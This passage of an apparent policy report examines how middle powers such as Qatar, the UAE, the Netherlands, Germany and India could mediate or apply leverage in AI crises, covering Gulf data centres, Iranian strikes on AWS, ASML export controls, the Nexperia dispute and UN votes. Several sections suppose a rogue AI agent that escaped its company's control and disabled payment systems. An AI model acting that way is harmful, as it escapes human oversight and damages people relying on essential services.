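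Discretion would help in either case, for instance if a government had to admit that one of its companies had lost control of the agent. Money would matter less, because a rich mediator could pay for emergency repairs in poorer countries whose banks had stopped working but could not buy a concession from the United States or China.

Neither Gulf state could enforce a promise made by Washington or Beijing. The prisoner exchanges suggest that the two sides could rely less on enforcement by dividing a bargain into small steps and taking each step at the same time. Each government might hand over the server logs for the same hour, check what it had received and then move on to the next hour. But logs are easier to fake than prisoners. A government could also shut down an agent in good faith and miss a copy running elsewhere.

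A mediator in an AI crisis would need technical judgement, which neither the Gaza talks nor the exchanges required to the same degree. The UAE has more of it than most states its size. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon language models, and the AI company G42 is among the largest in the region. But Beijing might not accept the findings of Emirati engineers whose employers depend on American chips, so the UAE would probably have to bring in specialists whom both sides had approved beforehand.

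Speed is also a problem, as it would be for a Swiss backchannel. The Taliban opened their Doha office in 2013 and reached an agreement with the United States seven years later, and even the first Gaza truce took weeks to negotiate.

Qatar has mediated much faster at least once. In June 2025 the United States joined Israel's war on Iran by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in reply, and air defences intercepted most of them. Qatar condemned the attack but kept talking to Tehran, and President Trump announced a ceasefire within hours. According to Deely's volume, Qatar's earlier role in US-Iran nuclear talks had made it acceptable as an intermediary. Iran had also given advance notice of the attack, which suggests that it did not want to escalate further. Mediation in an AI crisis could be as fast only if the channel already existed and both governments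 wanted to end the crisis.

### The data centres in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt in the first phase. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

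G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The 1-gigawatt phase, Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

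Only a small part of the campus is finished. G42's data centre company, Khazna, has completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and has begun commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned total. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the same milestone in December.

The United States attaches political conditions to the UAE's chip purchases. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. The two governments also promised to check who used the computing power, which they reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to G42, provided that G42 met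 security and reporting requirements. Washington could stop approving further sales if it disliked what the UAE was doing.

Qatar also plans to host AI infrastructure, though on a smaller scale than the UAE. Microsoft and Google run cloud data centres there. In December 2025 Qai, a company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Both states have joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain pact.

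### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. In the first days of March, it hit facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, drones directly struck two data centres in the UAE, and another drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

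Customers of several Emirati banks lost access to phone or online services. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* lists Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, along with two payment companies and Careem, an app for rides and food delivery. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its digital services after about 48 hours, according to The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026).

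At first, nobody outside the companies could be sure what had caused the disruption. *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (Khan, 2026) reported on 2 March that it was unclear whether the banks' problems were related to a fire at an AWS site. Ordinary cloud services had failed and no AI system had gone wrong, but the early uncertainty resembled that of an AI crisis.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that an accident such as a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others, but an attacker can choose to hit several. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE were badly impaired, with 25 services down and 34 others affected. The effects remained mostly local, whereas earlier AWS outages caused by software had spread around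 the world.

In September AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). By then most customers had moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as its reason.

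Besides attacking Amazon, Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The institute also reports that there was a second strike on AWS in Bahrain about a month after the first, and that the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have hit an Oracle facility in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location on a map. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

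Companies backed by the Emirati state continued work on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect their workers, the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But officials are changing the design. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that later phases would probably be spread across the country instead of filling one site of 26 square kilometres. The officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

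Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar also made defence agreements in April with Ukraine, which has years of experience in shooting down drones. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that states also keep reserve computing capacity abroad under their own legal control. This would keep some services running after an attack but would not make data centres at home less attractive targets.

### Whether a host can still mediate

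Hosting other countries' technology could help a mediator. Ali describes a Gulf policy of staying on good terms with every major power, relying on the United States for security and on China for trade. The UAE reduced its work with the Chinese company Huawei on 5G networks under American pressure, yet one of its telecom operators signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that the AWS centres in the Gulf served customers across the geopolitical spectrum. A host state that would lose business from every side has a strong reason to end a crisis quickly.

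Besides a reason to mediate, a mediator needs both rivals to believe that it will treat them alike. In AI, the UAE is closer to the United States than to China. It got its chips by agreeing to give up AI ties with China, and it needs American approval for more. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether an Emirati mediator would deliver a finding that embarrassed Washington.

Gupta's article gives more support to the view that hosting makes a state a party. In May 2026 the Pentagon finalised agreements with seven companies, including AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, to run advanced AI on its classified networks. The law of war protects civilian buildings unless they make an effective contribution to military action and attacking them offers a definite military advantage. Iran claims that the companies meet this test, and Gupta considers the claim legally arguable. She recommends that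 the companies put military and civilian work in separate facilities. Separation would also benefit host governments, if they could verify it and an attacker believed it.

Iran was already firing at Gulf states because they hosted American bases, so the UAE would probably have been attacked even without any AWS data centres. The strikes on the data centres are therefore weaker evidence against hosting them than they first appear. The data centres did give Iran another target, though, and ordinary people noticed the damage as soon as their banking apps failed.

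The UAE also kept mediating between Russia and Ukraine after the Iranian strikes, arranging exchanges in June, August and October 2026. Russia's defence ministry credited it in June even though the UAE had made a defence agreement with Ukraine two months earlier. Russia evidently cared more about getting its soldiers back than about the UAE's other commitments. A state that has lost its neutrality in one conflict can therefore still be neutral enough to mediate in another.

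Qatar faces a harder version of the problem, because it has mediated with governments that attacked it. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a compound in Doha where Hamas's negotiators were reportedly discussing an American ceasefire proposal. Milton's chapter in Deely calls this an unprecedented attack on the capital of an active mediator during talks. Qatar said it would continue mediating, and it helped bring about the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025. But Hamas considered moving its office, and other possible hosts learned that friendship with the United States might not protect them.

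The 2026 war put a similar strain on Qatar's position between the United States and Iran. A year earlier, Iran had attacked Qatar with missiles once, after announcing the attack in advance, and Qatar had turned to diplomacy the same day. In 2026, Iran fired repeatedly at Gulf states with American bases, including Qatar, which has the largest in the region. These attacks gave Qatar its own demands to make about compensation and future attacks, so it would find it harder to propose terms as a disinterested party. It may still be able to pass messages to Tehran, but it is unclear how much of its old role has survived.

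In a crisis between the United States and China, Qatar and the UAE's dependence on American technology would hinder their mediation more than the threat of Chinese missiles, which neither would have much reason to fear. They could still carry messages or bring in a third party such as Iran, but a technical finding would be more credible if it came from someone else.

If the rogue agent were running on servers in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would control the site and perhaps some of the evidence, but not all of it, since American law can compel American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. China would want to know what those records contained before Washington could alter them. The UAE could prepare by agreeing with both governments, and with the companies that run the servers, on which records to preserve and who may copy them.

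## The Netherlands and Germany as suppliers the chip industry cannot replace

The chips in Abu Dhabi's data centres, like almost all advanced AI chips, come from factories that depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf. Neither the United States nor China could replace these suppliers soon. But cutting off supplies would take months or years to do damage, and the United States controls some of the technology inside the machines. The dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025 showed that a shortage of much simpler chips can stop factories within weeks, and in that dispute China could apply pressure fastest.

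### What ASML and its German suppliers make

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Engineers estimate the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure with a simple formula:

feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the rest of the process. If k is 0.3, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, print features of about 43 nanometres. A standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has an aperture of 0.33, prints features of about 12 nanometres. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same wafer several times, but every extra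 exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

EUV light is hard to produce. Inside ASML's machine, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A laser made by Trumpf, near Stuttgart, hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has a vacuum inside and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Oberkochen, in southern Germany, and they are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre.

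ASML spent about two decades and more than €6 billion on EUV before chipmakers began using it for mass production in 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV during that time. A new competitor would need a working design and suppliers as good as Zeiss and Trumpf, which developed their parts with ASML over many years. ASML owns 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics business.

Germany has less leverage than the Netherlands, even though German companies make important parts of the machine. Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML, which is also in the European Union, and companies can generally move such goods within the EU without an export licence. To obstruct those deliveries, the German government would have to take an extraordinary step against a neighbour and its own exporters. The Dutch government already decides on export licences for the finished machines.

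Customers also need ASML after delivery. Tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the EUV light, and the laser chambers in DUV machines wear out. ASML's engineers replace parts, recalibrate the optics and update the software, often at the customer's factory. A chipmaker can run a machine without this help for a while, but more of its chips will be defective as the machine drifts out of adjustment.

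### Dutch export controls and American pressure

The Netherlands has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that The Hague blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. They spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026 and probably have over 300 in operation. They use these machines to make advanced chips by exposing wafers several times, including Huawei's Ascend, which Chinese AI developers rely on.

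The controls on DUV machines came in steps, and the United States usually moved first. In October 2022 it restricted sales by its own toolmakers and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer DUV immersion machines, which use a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of these models.

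The United States claimed control over exports of two older ASML models because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for those models, so that ASML would apply to the Dutch government instead. The Dutch government regained authority over issuing the licences, but did so by adopting roughly the American policy. In April 2025 it extended the controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

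American influence over ASML rests partly on technology. US national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV, and ASML could hardly build its machines without light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. The United States can also use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that defied the rule could lose access to American technology, pay fines and even have assets seized.

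In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* adds that the bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China, end the servicing of machines already there, and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law.

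Supporters of the bill think China is most exposed on servicing. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) argues that DUV machines need constant attention from ASML, and that allied toolmakers have kept supplying China after American companies had to stop. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

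John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, replies that China will build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway. He could be right, but a complete ban would probably make that happen sooner. As long as Chinese chipmakers can buy and maintain ASML's machines, they have little reason to accept worse domestic ones, so domestic toolmakers lose the orders and factory experience they need to improve. A complete ban would give those toolmakers both the orders and the experience.

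ASML could lose a lot of revenue, although estimates vary. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports Dassen's warning that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, or nearly €5 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so he may have been counting lost machine sales too. China made up about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, when AI demand has brought it record sales.

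The Dutch government has loudly opposed the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma lobbied in Washington in June and told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the United States risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

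For a few days in December, the Netherlands' eight months of lobbying over ASML seemed to be working. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and said it might slip into the next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But within a week, concerns about Nvidia outweighed the Dutch case. On 8 December negotiators in Congress released a text of the annual defence bill that included the MATCH Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg, reported that both chambers would probably vote within days. Support had grown after a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes this to bipartisan criticism of Huang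 and doubts about whether Nvidia had obeyed the export rules.

ASML could then be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law. Under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign firm risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. ASML could therefore violate Chinese rules if it stopped servicing a Chinese customer's machines to comply with American ones.

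### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other basic chips that cost a few cents each. Carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle, in parts such as door locks, headlights and braking systems. The company is based in Nijmegen, in the eastern Netherlands, and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It produces many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute it sent about 70% of its output, including German-made chips for German carmakers, to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing.

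The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used in this way before. His order let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia for a year. He said he feared that its managers were moving technology and production capacity to China.

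A day later, the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other Nexperia executives. It soon placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. Karremans denied that he had acted at America's request.

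China answered on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished components. The European carmakers' association warned of shortages on 16 October. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico on 28 October, and the German supplier Bosch cut working hours at its plant in Salzgitter. Volkswagen kept its German factories running but could not promise to do so for long. Nexperia's Dutch management then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. The Dutch side was now withholding supplies too, but this could only make the shortage worse for European customers.

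Karremans and the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, spoke by telephone on 21 October without a result. The deadlock began to ease when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year as part of a wider trade truce. On 1 November China said it would exempt some Nexperia exports from the ban, and deliveries resumed in the following days. A Dutch delegation then travelled to Beijing for talks, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. China welcomed this as a first step but objected that the court's measures remained in force.

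Four weeks passed between the export ban and the offer of exemptions. China could apply pressure fastest because its customs officers could stop finished chips and carmakers had little stock. Taking control of decisions in Nijmegen did not enable the Dutch government to operate a factory in Dongguan, and the chip supply it had acted to protect failed within weeks.

The United States had leverage over both sides. Its ownership rule had threatened Nexperia's business, and suspending the rule gave Beijing a reason to relent. German manufacturers had a great deal at stake but were not party to the deal, so they pressed The Hague, Brussels and Beijing to settle. The Netherlands could still bargain with its own order, but did so only after Washington and Beijing had agreed on the larger terms.

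The settlement restored deliveries but did not reunite the company. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and left Zhang suspended. By September the dispute had also reached Chinese courts, one of which froze about 2.14 billion yuan in assets of Nexperia and an affiliate, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect daily operations. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan in damages, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

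In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain in China (Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026)). Wingtech rejects the allegation. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims from the Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

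The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, although Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese business. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value between January and mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). China had the advantage in the first month, but Wingtech has suffered heavily since, and both halves of Nexperia now have reason to become less dependent on each other.

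### How long a cut-off takes to hurt

One way to compare these cases is by how long a cut-off would hurt the buyer. If the buyer has enough stock for S months and needs R months to find a substitute, the damage starts after month S and lasts R − S months. If the buyer can find a substitute before its stock runs out, the cut-off does no damage.

| Supply | Stock lasts (S) | Substitute takes (R) | Cut-off hurts |
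|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car chips | 1 month (illustrative) | 6 months (illustrative) | Months 1 to 6 |
| New DUV machines for Chinese memory makers | 36 months (reported) | 60 months (illustrative) | Months 36 to 60 |
| Servicing of DUV machines in China | 12–18 months (reported) | 36 months (illustrative) | From month 12–18 to month 36 |

According to IO+'s November article, China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. For servicing, S is therefore the time a factory can manage without that maintenance, rather than a physical stockpile.

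Nobody outside China knows how long Chinese chipmakers would need to learn to maintain the machines themselves. Critics of the MATCH Act warn that these companies might take apart, modify and copy the machines they have, as IO+ reported in October. A servicing ban would achieve little if they learned to maintain them within a year, but if it took five years, their factories could have more than three years of falling output.

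EUV machines do not fit in the table because the cut-off began in 2019 and China had no stock. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. By those estimates, the ban would have hurt China for nine to eleven years. Because EUV sales to China are already banned, the Netherlands cannot threaten to stop them in a future crisis. It could only offer to allow them, which Washington would almost certainly oppose.

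The ban may not have held. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). A single machine would have no supply of parts, so it would be far more useful to engineers who wanted to copy it than to a factory.

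Cutting off the cheapest products in the comparison can do damage soonest. Carmakers kept small stocks of Nexperia's chips because they expected deliveries to continue, not because the chips were expensive to store. A carmaker with six months' supply would be unaffected by the illustrative cut-off in the table. Threats therefore tend to work best the first time, before buyers build up stocks. Chinese memory makers have already responded to years of threatened controls by filling their factories with machines.

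The calculation leaves out retaliation. Suppose the Netherlands stopped servicing machines in China, and China responded by stopping exports of a mineral that European manufacturers had only three months' stock of. Even if Chinese yields began to fall after only 12 months, the Europeans would have run out nine months earlier. A government considering a cut-off needs to work out its own S as well as the other side's. Before the Nexperia order, the Dutch government could have asked carmakers how many weeks' supply of chips they had.

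Halting ASML's deliveries would be almost useless in a crisis that unfolds over hours. If an AI agent were disabling payment systems, as in the earlier example, a halt would not shut down any servers, because chips already in data centres can run for years. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. That would be fast enough, but it would only stop factories from making new chips. It would also not affect factories in mainland China, which have no officially supplied EUV machines.

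In the bargaining afterwards, governments might spend months negotiating limits on a type of agent, which would leave enough time for S and R to take effect. Servicing seems most useful here because a government can grant it in small portions. The Netherlands could, for example, license maintenance for six months at a time while China allowed outside experts to check certain server logs. Either side could stop if the other did. This arrangement would resemble the step-by-step prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine.

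The MATCH Act would make it much harder to trade servicing licences for Chinese restraint. If American law bans servicing outright, the Netherlands will either have no licence to offer or expose ASML to American penalties by offering one. The US government would also lose some flexibility, because a president who wanted to make such a trade might first have to persuade Congress.

The Netherlands also has leverage over the United States, because American chip designers such as Nvidia depend on factories in Taiwan that use ASML's machines. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that such leverage is valuable in almost any future, and most of all if American models pull far ahead, because it makes Washington reluctant to deny a supplier access to the best systems. That is a reason for the Netherlands to preserve its leverage rather than use it. If it withheld service from the Taiwanese factories,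 it would also cut off chips that Dutch companies need, and the United States might block Cymer's parts in retaliation.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. It covers minerals, chips, data centres and AI models. According to Brookings, it had 24 signatories by September 2026, including the European Union. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, India, Finland and Sweden joined before the June 2026 summit. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced their participation at the summit, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were to follow that week (Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). Singapore, Qatar and the UAE are also members, and at least seven of the nine middle powers on Chatham House's list now belong.

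France at first opposed the EU joining the initiative. French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it contradicted the EU's aim of relying less on foreign technology, including American technology. But the European Commission signed for the EU in June. It called the declaration a political statement without legal force, which may have made it easier for France to give way. After the EU joined, the French news site Atlantico argued in *Pax Silica* (2026) that Europe was aligning itself with Washington's technical standards and accepting a lasting dependence.

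The group could be useful against China. Its members could stockpile critical minerals and pay for new refineries outside China, which would lengthen S and shorten R in the timing model. If such a group had prepared for the Nexperia dispute by expanding chip packaging in Malaysia or the Philippines, where Nexperia already had plants, the Chinese ban would have hurt less. Such projects take years, so members will not know for some time whether they work.

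Pax Silica has given its members no visible protection against the United States. The Netherlands announced that it was joining in the same month that Sjoerdsma was in Washington fighting the MATCH Act. Japan, whose toolmakers the bill also threatens, was already a member, but Congress still went ahead with the bill. To pool their leverage, suppliers would have to decide together when to use it, including against Washington. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration that Washington drafted and manages, and it has no procedure for such decisions. Middle powers would need a different organisation to combine their chokepoints and stop the development of superintelligence, as some writers want them to do.

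The draft State Department letter of August 2026 suggests that Washington might object to cooperation among middle powers. Under the draft, recipients could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, and Brookings points out that the phrase is broad enough to cover middle-power cooperation that has nothing to do with Beijing.

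The Netherlands and Germany are more likely to combine their influence through the EU, which Sjoerdsma turned to when he needed allies. Since the end of 2023 the EU has had a law against economic coercion that lets it restrict trade, including exports, with a country that puts pressure on one of its members. France's support would matter, because a qualified majority of member states must agree that coercion has occurred. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case and the governments then take about two more to decide, so the full process can take longer than the Nexperia shortage lasted.

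## India and the contested votes on AI and weapons

France's vote could determine whether the EU uses its coercion law, but few international votes on AI have been close enough for one state to decide the result. The UN General Assembly has passed its resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI by very large majorities, but in Geneva in November 2026, Russia's objections outweighed the wishes of about a hundred states. Washington and Beijing would both like India's support, but India could not have changed the result of any of these votes by switching sides.

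### When a vote can decide something

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote. An ordinary resolution passes if more states vote for it than against it, and abstentions do not count. A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The Assembly can set up UN bodies and commission reports, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons, can produce rules that bind the states that ratify them. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Any party can therefore block a text, however many others support it.

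Each government signs a summit declaration or declines to, without a vote, and none can stop the others from signing. One more signature adds little unless it comes from a state whose conduct the declaration is meant to change.

A middle power has a deciding vote only under fairly special conditions. Suppose governments create a council of nine to rule on AI incidents, and a decision needs six votes. Three members follow Washington, three follow Beijing and three follow neither. In the example of the AI agent that disables payment systems, Washington proposes that inspectors copy server logs, and Beijing objects. Washington has three votes and needs all three unaligned members to reach six, as Beijing would for a proposal of its own. Any unaligned member can therefore defeat either side's proposal or ask for something in return for its support.

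If Washington and Beijing agree on the inspection, their six combined votes are enough to approve it. The unaligned members can complain, but they can't stop it or demand changes.

Counting the combinations, with each bloc and each unaligned member treated as one player, gives the same result. For any one unaligned member, the other four players can vote yes or no in 16 ways. Its vote settles the outcome in only two of them, when one bloc and the other two unaligned members vote yes and the other bloc votes no. The great powers disagree in both cases. Each bloc, by contrast, settles the outcome in eight of its 16 combinations.

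If five votes were enough, each of the three unaligned members would have less bargaining power, because Washington would need only two of them and could play them off against one another.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the United States and China disagree on such a matter, either can veto the decision, and swing votes cannot override the veto.

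Procedural decisions are an exception, because no member can veto them. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China, India and the UAE abstained. The motion needed nine votes, so it would have failed if three of the eleven had abstained, although a majority of UN members could still have requested a session. The Assembly met the next day and passed a resolution against the invasion on 2 March. The Council could call a session on an AI crisis in the same way, and this may be the most likely way for a few middle powers' votes to matter within days.

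### The General Assembly's record

The Assembly votes on weapons drafts twice, first in the First Committee, where every member state has a seat, and some weeks later in the full Assembly. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Subject | Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
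| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Military AI | 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| Military AI | 2025 | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

The committee took up autonomous weapons again in 2026. In *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported 163 votes for the resolution.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* summarises the three resolutions of 2025, which make modest demands. The one on autonomous weapons called on the parties to the weapons convention to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiations". The one on military AI arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The one on nuclear command had the strongest wording, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear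 weapons.

None of these votes was close. The resolution on nuclear command had the most abstentions, but even if all 44 abstainers had voted against it, it would have passed by 118 to 53, a majority of more than two-thirds. In the 2024 committee vote on military AI, only North Korea and Russia were opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States voted against a similar text, but it still passed, with one more vote in favour than in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

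The nine middle powers have mostly voted with the majority. In the 2023 committee vote on autonomous weapons, India voted against and the UAE abstained, according to the United Nations. None of the nine opposed or abstained in the Assembly's December 2025 votes on autonomous weapons and military AI, so all nine voted in favour unless one missed a vote.

Britain broke with the majority by voting against the resolution on nuclear command, along with the United States, Russia, France, Israel, North Korea and three others. The other eight middle powers did not vote against it, and neither did China. Britain had promised in 2022, with the United States and France, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it presumably objected to the resolution itself rather than to the principle of human control. In a crisis involving nuclear systems, though, many governments would remember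 Britain's vote better than its earlier promise.

A group of middle powers could have swung one recent vote on AI. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a text on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the text. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which reports 42 abstentions, Russia wrote the draft and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them.

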